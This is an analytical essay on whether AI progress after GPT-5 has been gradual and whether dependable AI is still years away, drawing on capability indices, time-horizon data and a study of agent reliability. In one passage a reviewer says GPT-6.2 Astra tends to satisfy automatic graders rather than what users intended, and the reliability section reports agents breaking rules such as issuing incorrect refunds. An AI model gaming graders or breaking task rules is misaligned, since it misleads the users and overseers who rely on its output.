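# Will AI progress after GPT-5 leave years to adjust before reliable AI arrives?

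## What was claimed after GPT-5, and what do the terms mean?

GPT-5 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. OpenAI released it in August 2025. About a week later, in the New Yorker essay *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport based a forecast on its lukewarm reception. If the sceptics were right, he wrote, AI tools would make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years. Many people would use them regularly but for limited purposes. Programming and academia would change dramatically, and a few occupations such as voice acting might nearly disappear, but the job market as a whole might escape massive disruption. He called this period a "reprieve" and urged readers to use it to prepare, for instance by writing effective regulation.

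The forecast rested on how earlier models had improved. In 2020 an OpenAI team under Jared Kaplan published evidence that language models get better along a predictable curve as developers enlarge them and train them on more text, a pattern called a scaling law. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. Then, according to press reports that Newport cites, OpenAI's next big model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Developers turned to post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on text, for example by rewarding good behaviour on particular kinds of task or letting the model compute for longer before it answers. Newport judged the resulting gains useful but narrow, and clearest in programming.

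His title suggests a plateau, and Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary for his own blog, asked whether current AI was about as good as it would be "for a while". A plateau and a gradual climb are different predictions. A large improvement within a year refutes the plateau, while a gradual climb can cover a great distance. Nor did a later date for very capable AI depend on believing in a stall. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported progress that year as probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, and still concluded that artificial general intelligence before 2029 had become substantially less likely. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that performs at least as well as people across a wide variety of tasks.)

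### Marcus's case against scaling

Among sceptics, Newport relied most on Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In a post a couple of weeks before the release, Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would be far better than GPT-4 but would still make foolish errors that nobody could fully anticipate, invent facts fluently, and produce output too erratic for other software to depend on. He took nearly every word of the post from an essay he had written about GPT-4 at Christmas 2022, changing the model's name and trimming a few lines. On launch day, in *GPT-5 hot take*, he granted "good progress on many fronts" but saw no giant leap.

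On 9 August, Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, attributed the errors to distribution shift. A model learns from a body of examples, its training distribution, and does well on questions that resemble them. It may fail on questions that differ systematically from those examples, however many it has seen, because it has learned regularities in the examples without the general rule behind them. Marcus often cites chess, where models still make illegal moves even though their training text contains a great many games. In 1998 he had shown a failure of this kind in the neural networks of the time. A new study from Arizona State University called the step-by-step reasoning of language models "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and Marcus took it as proof that the weakness had remained through every improvement since then. On this view, scaling widens the range of questions on which a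 model is safe to use, but there will always be questions outside that range.

In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, a September opinion piece for The New York Times, Marcus (2025) argued that AGI by 2027 looked "remote" and that trustworthy AI would need new ideas to replace scaling. He proposed three from cognitive science. First, systems should keep explicit world models, meaning internal records of the things in a situation and how they behave. Second, developers should build in basic concepts of time, space and causality. Third, they should combine neural networks with older rule-based methods, an approach researchers call neurosymbolic AI.

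Newport reported Marcus's view that new techniques could bring AGI as early as the 2030s. Marcus has not given an earlier date since. According to *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), the software company Antithesis's summary of an onstage interview, he expects the missing breakthroughs to take at least a decade, which would put AGI no earlier than about 2036.

Marcus's diagnosis looks stronger than his forecast of when reliable AI will arrive. He predicted that a kind of error would persist, and any model that errs at all will seem to prove him right. What matters to a user is how often the error occurs, and he conceded in the Times that GPT-5 hallucinates at a lower rate than its predecessors. His argument has also changed. In the 2026 interview he said that the big AI companies had quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods, and he gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming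 assistant, as an example. If he is right, some of the techniques he was waiting for are already in products, though he counts others as still missing, and the need for new ideas no longer clearly implies a wait of many years. By November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) was resting much of his case on money, arguing that even if the models are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors have put in.

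### Three claims in one

Readers could take from all this a reassuring picture made up of three claims. The pace claim is that AI progress is gradual. The reliability claim is that AI that people can depend on is years away. The adjustment claim is that society can use those years to get ready. Social adjustment means the changes in law, work, education and security that prepare a society for a technology.

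Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. If progress is smooth but fast, the pace claim is true, but dependable systems may still arrive within two or three years, making the reliability claim false. If abilities improve suddenly while error rates barely change, the pace claim is false but the reliability claim is still true. The adjustment claim can be false even when the other two are true, either because legislatures and schools don't use the time to adjust or because undependable systems do serious damage before dependable ones exist.

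Marcus and Newport do not accept all of these claims without reservation. In the Times, Marcus asked government to legislate at once against misinformation, deepfakes, cybercrime and other harms he thought the public was already suffering, which suggests he did not expect a quiet interval. A year later, Newport (2026) went further in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He still described language models' abilities as "jagged and limited", but argued that the models could do enormous harm if companies gave them hacking tools and let them run for days without supervision.

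Marcus's forecast of the 2030s is for AGI, which is about breadth. He does think that trustworthy AI and AGI need the same new ideas, but that is a view about research rather than a forecast for every dependable tool. A system might become dependable at one narrow job, such as sorting invoices, long before any system is general.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how limited the damage is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws these four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have had to define reliability carefully. A consistent system gives the same result when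 a user runs the same task again. A robust one still works when a tool times out or when the user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A predictable one can identify when it is likely to fail. The fourth dimension, which the paper calls safety, is about how severe the failures are. Accuracy scores miss this because they count a formatting slip and a deleted database equally, as one failed task each.

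Their examples come from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. As Newport describes it, an ordinary program sends the model a description of the goal and the current state, requests the next action, executes the reply, updates the description with the result, and repeats. A capable model can easily be unreliable in such a loop. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, contrasted agents that had become impressively good at programming with OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent, which in one case spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the industry should have announced a decade of the agent rather than a year.

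The two properties can differ widely in the same agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others. In five attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ.

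| Success rate per attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 95% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 99.5% |

Moving from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the failure rate tenfold, which engineers call adding a nine of reliability. Pass@5 is close to its ceiling before the success rate reaches 90%, so almost all the improvement from later nines appears in pass^5. Which measure matters depends on the use. A programmer who can run five versions of some code against automatic tests needs only one that works, so pass@k is the right guide. A company whose agent handles refunds needs every run to be correct, which is what pass^k measures.

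The assumption of independence matters here. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest also has an average accuracy of 80%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%, because repeating a task doesn't change the result. Users can learn which tasks not to give this agent. They can't do that with an agent that fails at random, even though its average accuracy is the same.

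Two of the terms, hallucination and calibration, concern predictability. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. It is harmful largely because a reader who sees no sign of doubt has no reason to check it. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Such a system may err often and still be useful, because its user knows which answers to verify.

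### Reliable enough for what?

How often a system must succeed to count as reliable depends on the task. An agent that fails once in five attempts is good enough to write first drafts but not to fly a plane. Rabanser and colleagues cite two strict engineering targets. The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. SIL 4, the strictest grade in an international standard for industrial safety systems, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Both targets count only dangerous or catastrophic failures, so a system can get closer to them by failing less often or by making its failures less harmful.

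The number of failures also depends on how often an agent is used. At 99% success, a person who asks an agent for one report a week will get a bad one about every two years, while a firm that uses it for 1,000 refunds a day will get about ten wrong every day.

AI use is called augmentation if a person checks the output before it takes effect, and automation if nobody does. Augmentation tolerates far more error, so Marcus can call language models useful for coding, writing and brainstorming, where people remain directly involved, while denying in the same paragraph that they have ever deserved trust. But checking takes time, and if it takes as long as doing the job, the tool has saved none. In Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 people around the world about AI, the most common concern was unreliability, including the burden of verification, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

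Reliable AI will therefore arrive at different times for different tasks, so any claim that it is years away needs to specify the task. It will come sooner for tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to spot than for tasks where they are dangerous or hidden.

### Gradual does not mean slow

The pace claim also depends on the word "gradual", which readers easily misread. It means without sudden jumps, at any speed, so steady doubling is gradual.

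The best-known example is the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, an autumn 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick called the gains at 50% "startlingly regular" and counted eight doublings, from about four minutes to about 17 hours in April 2026. After that, METR said its methods could no longer measure the best models accurately. Someone looking only at each step might have called the whole period incremental, although the total increase was 256-fold.

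A model with a 17-hour horizon at a 50% success rate still fails on half of the tasks of that length, so the figure mainly measures capability rather than reliability. The horizon could keep doubling for some time before a firm would trust a model to do such a task unchecked.

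## Has progress since GPT-5 been gradual?

The name GPT-5 covered several models. A fast model answered easy questions, a slower reasoning model worked through harder ones before replying, and a program called a router chose between them. OpenAI also offered a more powerful Pro version. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power (compute) than GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pre-training (the initial training on text) would have taken about 10²⁷ calculations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

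OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training had become more productive. Before reasoning models appeared around September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind those models let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training makes a model with $20 million of pre-training as good as one with $200 million. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch's uncertain figures.

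This made GPT-5 a poor test of whether scaling had stalled, since such a test requires a bigger training run. GPT-4.5 is better evidence for the sceptics, because OpenAI did scale that model up. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. But GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so its results don't show what a very large model could do with the new post-training.

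### What people replied at the time

Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* says its writer was too hasty in calling GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release" the day before. Earlier leaps came from huge increases in compute, and Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, confirmed that there was no such increase this time.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), blamed the launch and the name. The router broke, users ran into usage limits, and many people judged the fast model when they should have judged the reasoning one. They also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and forgot the models in between. Later index scores from Epoch AI support this last point. GPT-4 scores 126, o3 147 and GPT-5 150, so most of the gain had already come with o3, four months before GPT-5.

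Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025), agreed that the step was small but said it was the size that past trends predicted. His model forecast a METR time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, well within his range. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the result "somewhat above-trend", so she and Wildeford disagreed slightly about where the trend lay. Wildeford also argued that GPT-5 should have been a leap if reasoning models were improving explosively during 2025, as some people had expected after OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024.

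### The index kept climbing

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to check these replies. Epoch combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

After GPT-5, the record score on Epoch AI's index rose in small steps, from 153 in November 2025 to 155 in December, 156 in February 2026, 159 in March and 162 in April. No step was much larger than three points. Epoch fits a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier models without reasoning. The line predicts a score of about 165 for early September 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship released that month, falls inside this interval in every edition of the index, with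 a score of 167 at one point, 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 in November.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, barely fits the line. It scored 174, when the line predicted about 168 and the top of the 90% interval was about 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but called the score "just one data point". That caution seems right. About one model in twenty should land above a 90% interval by chance, and Epoch had fitted the line to models released no later than June. Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, although this moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. A second record well above the line would be much harder to explain in these ways.

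With Fable 5.2 included, the index has risen 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5. The previous 24 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, took 29 months. A point may not represent the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

It is also uncertain whether the trend is a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best predictions came from using two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well. On the fourth measure, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, the paper found no acceleration.

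An index's results also depend on which tests it includes. OpenAI's launch table uses an older version of a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and it puts Astra only 0.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the gap between the same two models at 6 points on a revised version with different tests. In November, about ten weeks after Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched it at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the testing company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

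### Sudden jumps on single tests

Single benchmarks show a much rougher picture. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive environments) | 7.8% | 99.9%, with different settings |
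| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific research tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Within two months, OpenAI's best score nearly tripled on one test and hardly moved on others. Epoch corrected the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so scores on version 2 aren't comparable with scores from 2025. ARC-AGI-2, on which GPT-5 had trailed xAI's Grok 4, has little room left to show improvement.

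The ARC-AGI-3 figure needs the most care because OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that passes a task to a model and manages what the model remembers, and changed two settings. OpenAI says the changes match real use better and do not target this test. With the standard harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, Astra scored 62.7%, still about double the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the result "a meaningful step change".

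Scores on a single test can jump suddenly while an index of ability rises steadily. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a statistical model in which each AI model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives an S-shaped curve. If a is 4 and θ rises steadily from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it, the chance of success goes from 12% to 88%. The score on a benchmark made of questions with about the same difficulty therefore rises sharply over that stretch and barely changes before or after it.

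The change is still sudden for someone whose job resembles that one test. An average over dozens of benchmarks doesn't show when AI can first do a particular task.

The ARC-AGI result also bears on Marcus's argument about distribution shift, because the test puts models in environments they have not seen before. A high score is evidence against the strongest version of his claim, that models cannot cope with novelty. That evidence is not conclusive, because a developer can train a model on similar puzzles, which makes the test less novel.

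### How METR measures the time horizon

METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a collection, mostly in software. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from 1 hour to 4.5 hours.

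In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and published the results as *Time Horizon 1.1*. GPT-5's estimated time horizon changed to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model itself had not changed. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 5 hours 20 minutes before a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring.

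How fast progress has been depends on the starting date. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Epoch AI found a smaller change in the same measure. It estimated that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time by less than a third, whereas METR's figure since 2024 is less than half its figure for the whole series. Each estimate depends on a handful of models, so they are better treated as a range than as conflicting facts.

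METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. When the best model can do most of the longest tasks, few are left to show where it starts to fail, and one or two results can shift the estimate by hours. Mollick's count of doublings ends at 17 hours, so its last figure is unreliable, and the chart can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since.

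### Gradual but not slow

Up to September 2026, the index rose gradually, much as Newport expected. Each record was slightly higher than the last, and a straight line fit the trend well. Fable 5.2's score may be the first departure from that trend, or it may be noise.

The idea that the advances would be slow is much harder to defend. In August 2025, mathematics was one of the fields where GPT-5 looked least impressive to experts. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Wildeford cited, did not find it noticeably better for his work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade until, shortly before, the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. In late November, Mowshowitz reported a far larger result in *AI #196* (2026), a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis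 by Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of primes. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Anthropic had cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A claim this big needs confirmation from mathematicians, but the case against "slow" doesn't depend on it.

### What the scores leave open about ordinary work

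A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, but not in most office work. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Tasks with checkable answers are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so formal tests give too much weight to the tasks on which models are improving fastest, as Wildeford pointed out in 2025. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own finding of acceleration, because the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress is uneven even in these fields. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

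Epoch ran a more direct test, giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the models could not yet automate Epoch. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six more models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This is a small sample from one research group, and a model can be very useful without meeting that standard. Still, Epoch's staff compile the index, so they are well placed to judge whether a model with a record score could do their jobs.

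Part of the difficulty may be working out what a person wants. In his review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user asked for. He also thought it was very good at producing whatever an automatic grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reported that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new models very smart but conceded that the company had more to do to make them "nice to work with".

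## Has reliability improved as fast as capability?

A firm that gives work to an AI agent needs to know how consistently the agent will perform when it repeats the same task. Most published scores don't show this, because developers usually run a benchmark once and report the average. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran two benchmarks repeatedly and under varied conditions, on models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that reliability improved only slightly over those two years while accuracy climbed.

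The paper's own data suggest that reliability lags capability by less than its headline claim implies. Where the published figures allow a check, the share of tasks that a model completes on every attempt rose about as fast as its accuracy. Rule-breaking also fell sharply. The clearest lag is that, on open-ended tasks, newer models are often no better than older ones at telling which of their own answers are wrong.

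### Twelve measures of reliability

The group split its four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) into twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | Repeated runs use the same mix of actions, such as searches and file edits |
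| Consistency | Action order | Repeated runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or field names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the user words the request differently |
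| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | Stated confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | The violations that do occur are minor |

An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. To measure discrimination, the researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination,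 is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The group calculates an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight, using only the Brier score for predictability. It reports safety separately, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

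Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that nobody can yet calculate this probability for agents. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, and an agent may encounter web pages, tools and requests that its designers never listed. The twelve metrics are a substitute that anyone can compute now.

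### How the tests worked

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and the agent must give a short answer that matches the correct one. People get more than 90% of them right. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

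Their protocol called for five runs of every task. Language models choose words partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. The researchers set it to zero where they could, so that most of the remaining variation would come from small numerical differences in the servers' calculations. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each request in five ways, using the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. In other runs, they changed date formats and data field names, or made tools fail.

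After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as an incorrect refund amount or a skipped identity check.

### What improved and what didn't

The agents were inconsistent, often failing at tasks they had solved before. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for consistency in action types and 0.61 for consistency in action order, according to the *Provider* page for Google on the group's dashboard. Its resource score of 0.69 means that quantities such as cost and time typically varied by about 37% of their average between runs of the same task. This variation matters to a firm setting a budget, but much less to a customer who only wants the right refund.

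On the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, but the test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, faults affect 20% of calls, and the testing software itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and finally 70% chance of recovery. About 10% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after all three retries, so about 2% of an agent's calls would end in a lasting error.

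Rewording the request reduced accuracy more. Scores for prompt robustness range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a misread request can send the agent on an entirely different search of the open web, than on τ-bench, where it can lead to only a few possible actions.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some new models are worse than their predecessors. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 for discrimination on GAIA, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released a year later, scored 0.57, not far above guessing. The group also tested having each agent skip the tasks where its confidence was lowest. On τ-bench, this worked no better for most models than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved,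 and only modestly.

Safety has improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, broke a rule in 50 of 78 attempts at the airline tasks, going by its compliance score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did so in 4, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, in 5. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 implies an average severity of 0.6, slightly above medium on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. That average could easily be off, since it is based on only five violations.

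Overall, the group found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. It suggested that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because the choice of actions is narrow. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

### A task that always fails gets a perfect score

The finding about consistency depends heavily on the formula used to measure it. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five of its runs succeed. If four succeed, it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so one failure lowers the task's score by almost two-thirds. If three succeed, it scores 0.04.

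The formula treats success and failure alike, so a task that an agent fails in all five runs also scores 1. The group chose this deliberately, to separate how often an agent fails from whether its failures follow a pattern. But this choice makes models harder to compare over time. If a new model succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task that the old model could never do, outcome consistency for that task falls from 1 to 0.64. If it succeeds on only 50%, the score falls to 0.

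As models improve, tasks move from "always fails" through "sometimes works" to "always works", so outcome consistency should fall before it rises. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows this pattern across its 15 agents. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate at 17%, scores 0.80. The ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% score 0.55 to 0.73, and the four most accurate, at 74% to 80%, score 0.81 to 0.87.

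This casts doubt on one of the group's explanations. In its *Key Findings*, the group reports that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggests that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. That may be true, but a weak model can also look consistent because it keeps failing. The group itself gives this explanation in the paper for the high consistency of some models on GAIA's hardest questions.

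### How often does a success repeat?

A user would probably ask the simpler question of whether an agent that did the job correctly today will do so again tomorrow. The dashboard's pages on *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* contain enough detail to answer this for the airline tasks.

GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. (Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%.) A task scores 1 if its three runs all agree. If they disagree, the success rate p is one-third or two-thirds, and the task scores 1/9. GPT-5.5's average score of 0.829 over 26 tasks adds up to 21 and five-ninths, so its runs agreed on 21 tasks and disagreed on 5. The same steps work for the other two models.

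| Airline tasks in τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks that succeeded in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks that failed in all three runs | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Chance that a success repeats | 56% | 87% | 92% |

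Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07 between the first model and the last, but the share of tasks that succeeded on every run rose from at most 12% to about 70%, a gain at least as large as the gain in accuracy. The last row gives the chance that, after one successful run, another run of the same task also succeeds. The chance that the other run fails fell from 44% to 8%.

The result is similar for Google's models on GAIA, the benchmark where the group saw the least progress. The chance that a success repeats is about 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 93% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For GPT-5.5 it is only between 75% and 80%, so that model's good record with airline bookings doesn't carry over to open-ended research. Gemini 3.5 Flash's higher figure also suggests that the tasks in GAIA don't make low consistency inevitable.

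These figures come from few tasks, and the table compares models from two companies. The chance of a repeat also tends to rise with accuracy, since a model rarely fails tasks that are easy for it. The group's formula is therefore better for measuring reliability separately from capability. But for someone waiting for dependable AI, it doesn't matter whether a model stopped failing because it became more capable or more consistent.

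The temperature setting may also have made newer models look less consistent. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so the researchers left them at their default settings and ran the other models at zero, which minimizes randomness. Most of the older models in the study ran at zero, but many of the newer ones did not.

### What goes into the overall score

Outcome consistency is only one-ninth of the overall reliability score, so it can't account for the whole lag. The other parts also distort the comparison, though not all in the same direction.

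Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had little room to improve. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness on the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.5. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the overall score rose from 0.70 to 0.89, almost entirely because predictability rose from 0.38 to 0.84. The overall score doesn't include safety, where violations fell about tenfold.

Predictability has the opposite problem, because it rises with accuracy almost automatically. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, so its Brier-based score equals its accuracy. Its calibration score also equals its accuracy. If the agent becomes more accurate, both scores improve even though it is no better at judging when it will fail. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the Brier-based score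 is 0.93.

Google's models seem to be close to this case. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 71.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the calibration score rose from 0.77 to 0.83. If the newer model was overconfident throughout, as the paper reports of agents on this benchmark, its average stated confidence was about 99%, and its calibration improved because it was right more often. Its discrimination got worse, falling from 0.67 to 0.57. GPT-5.5, by contrast, has an accuracy of 79.5% and a calibration score of 0.89, well above the score that constant certainty would give it.

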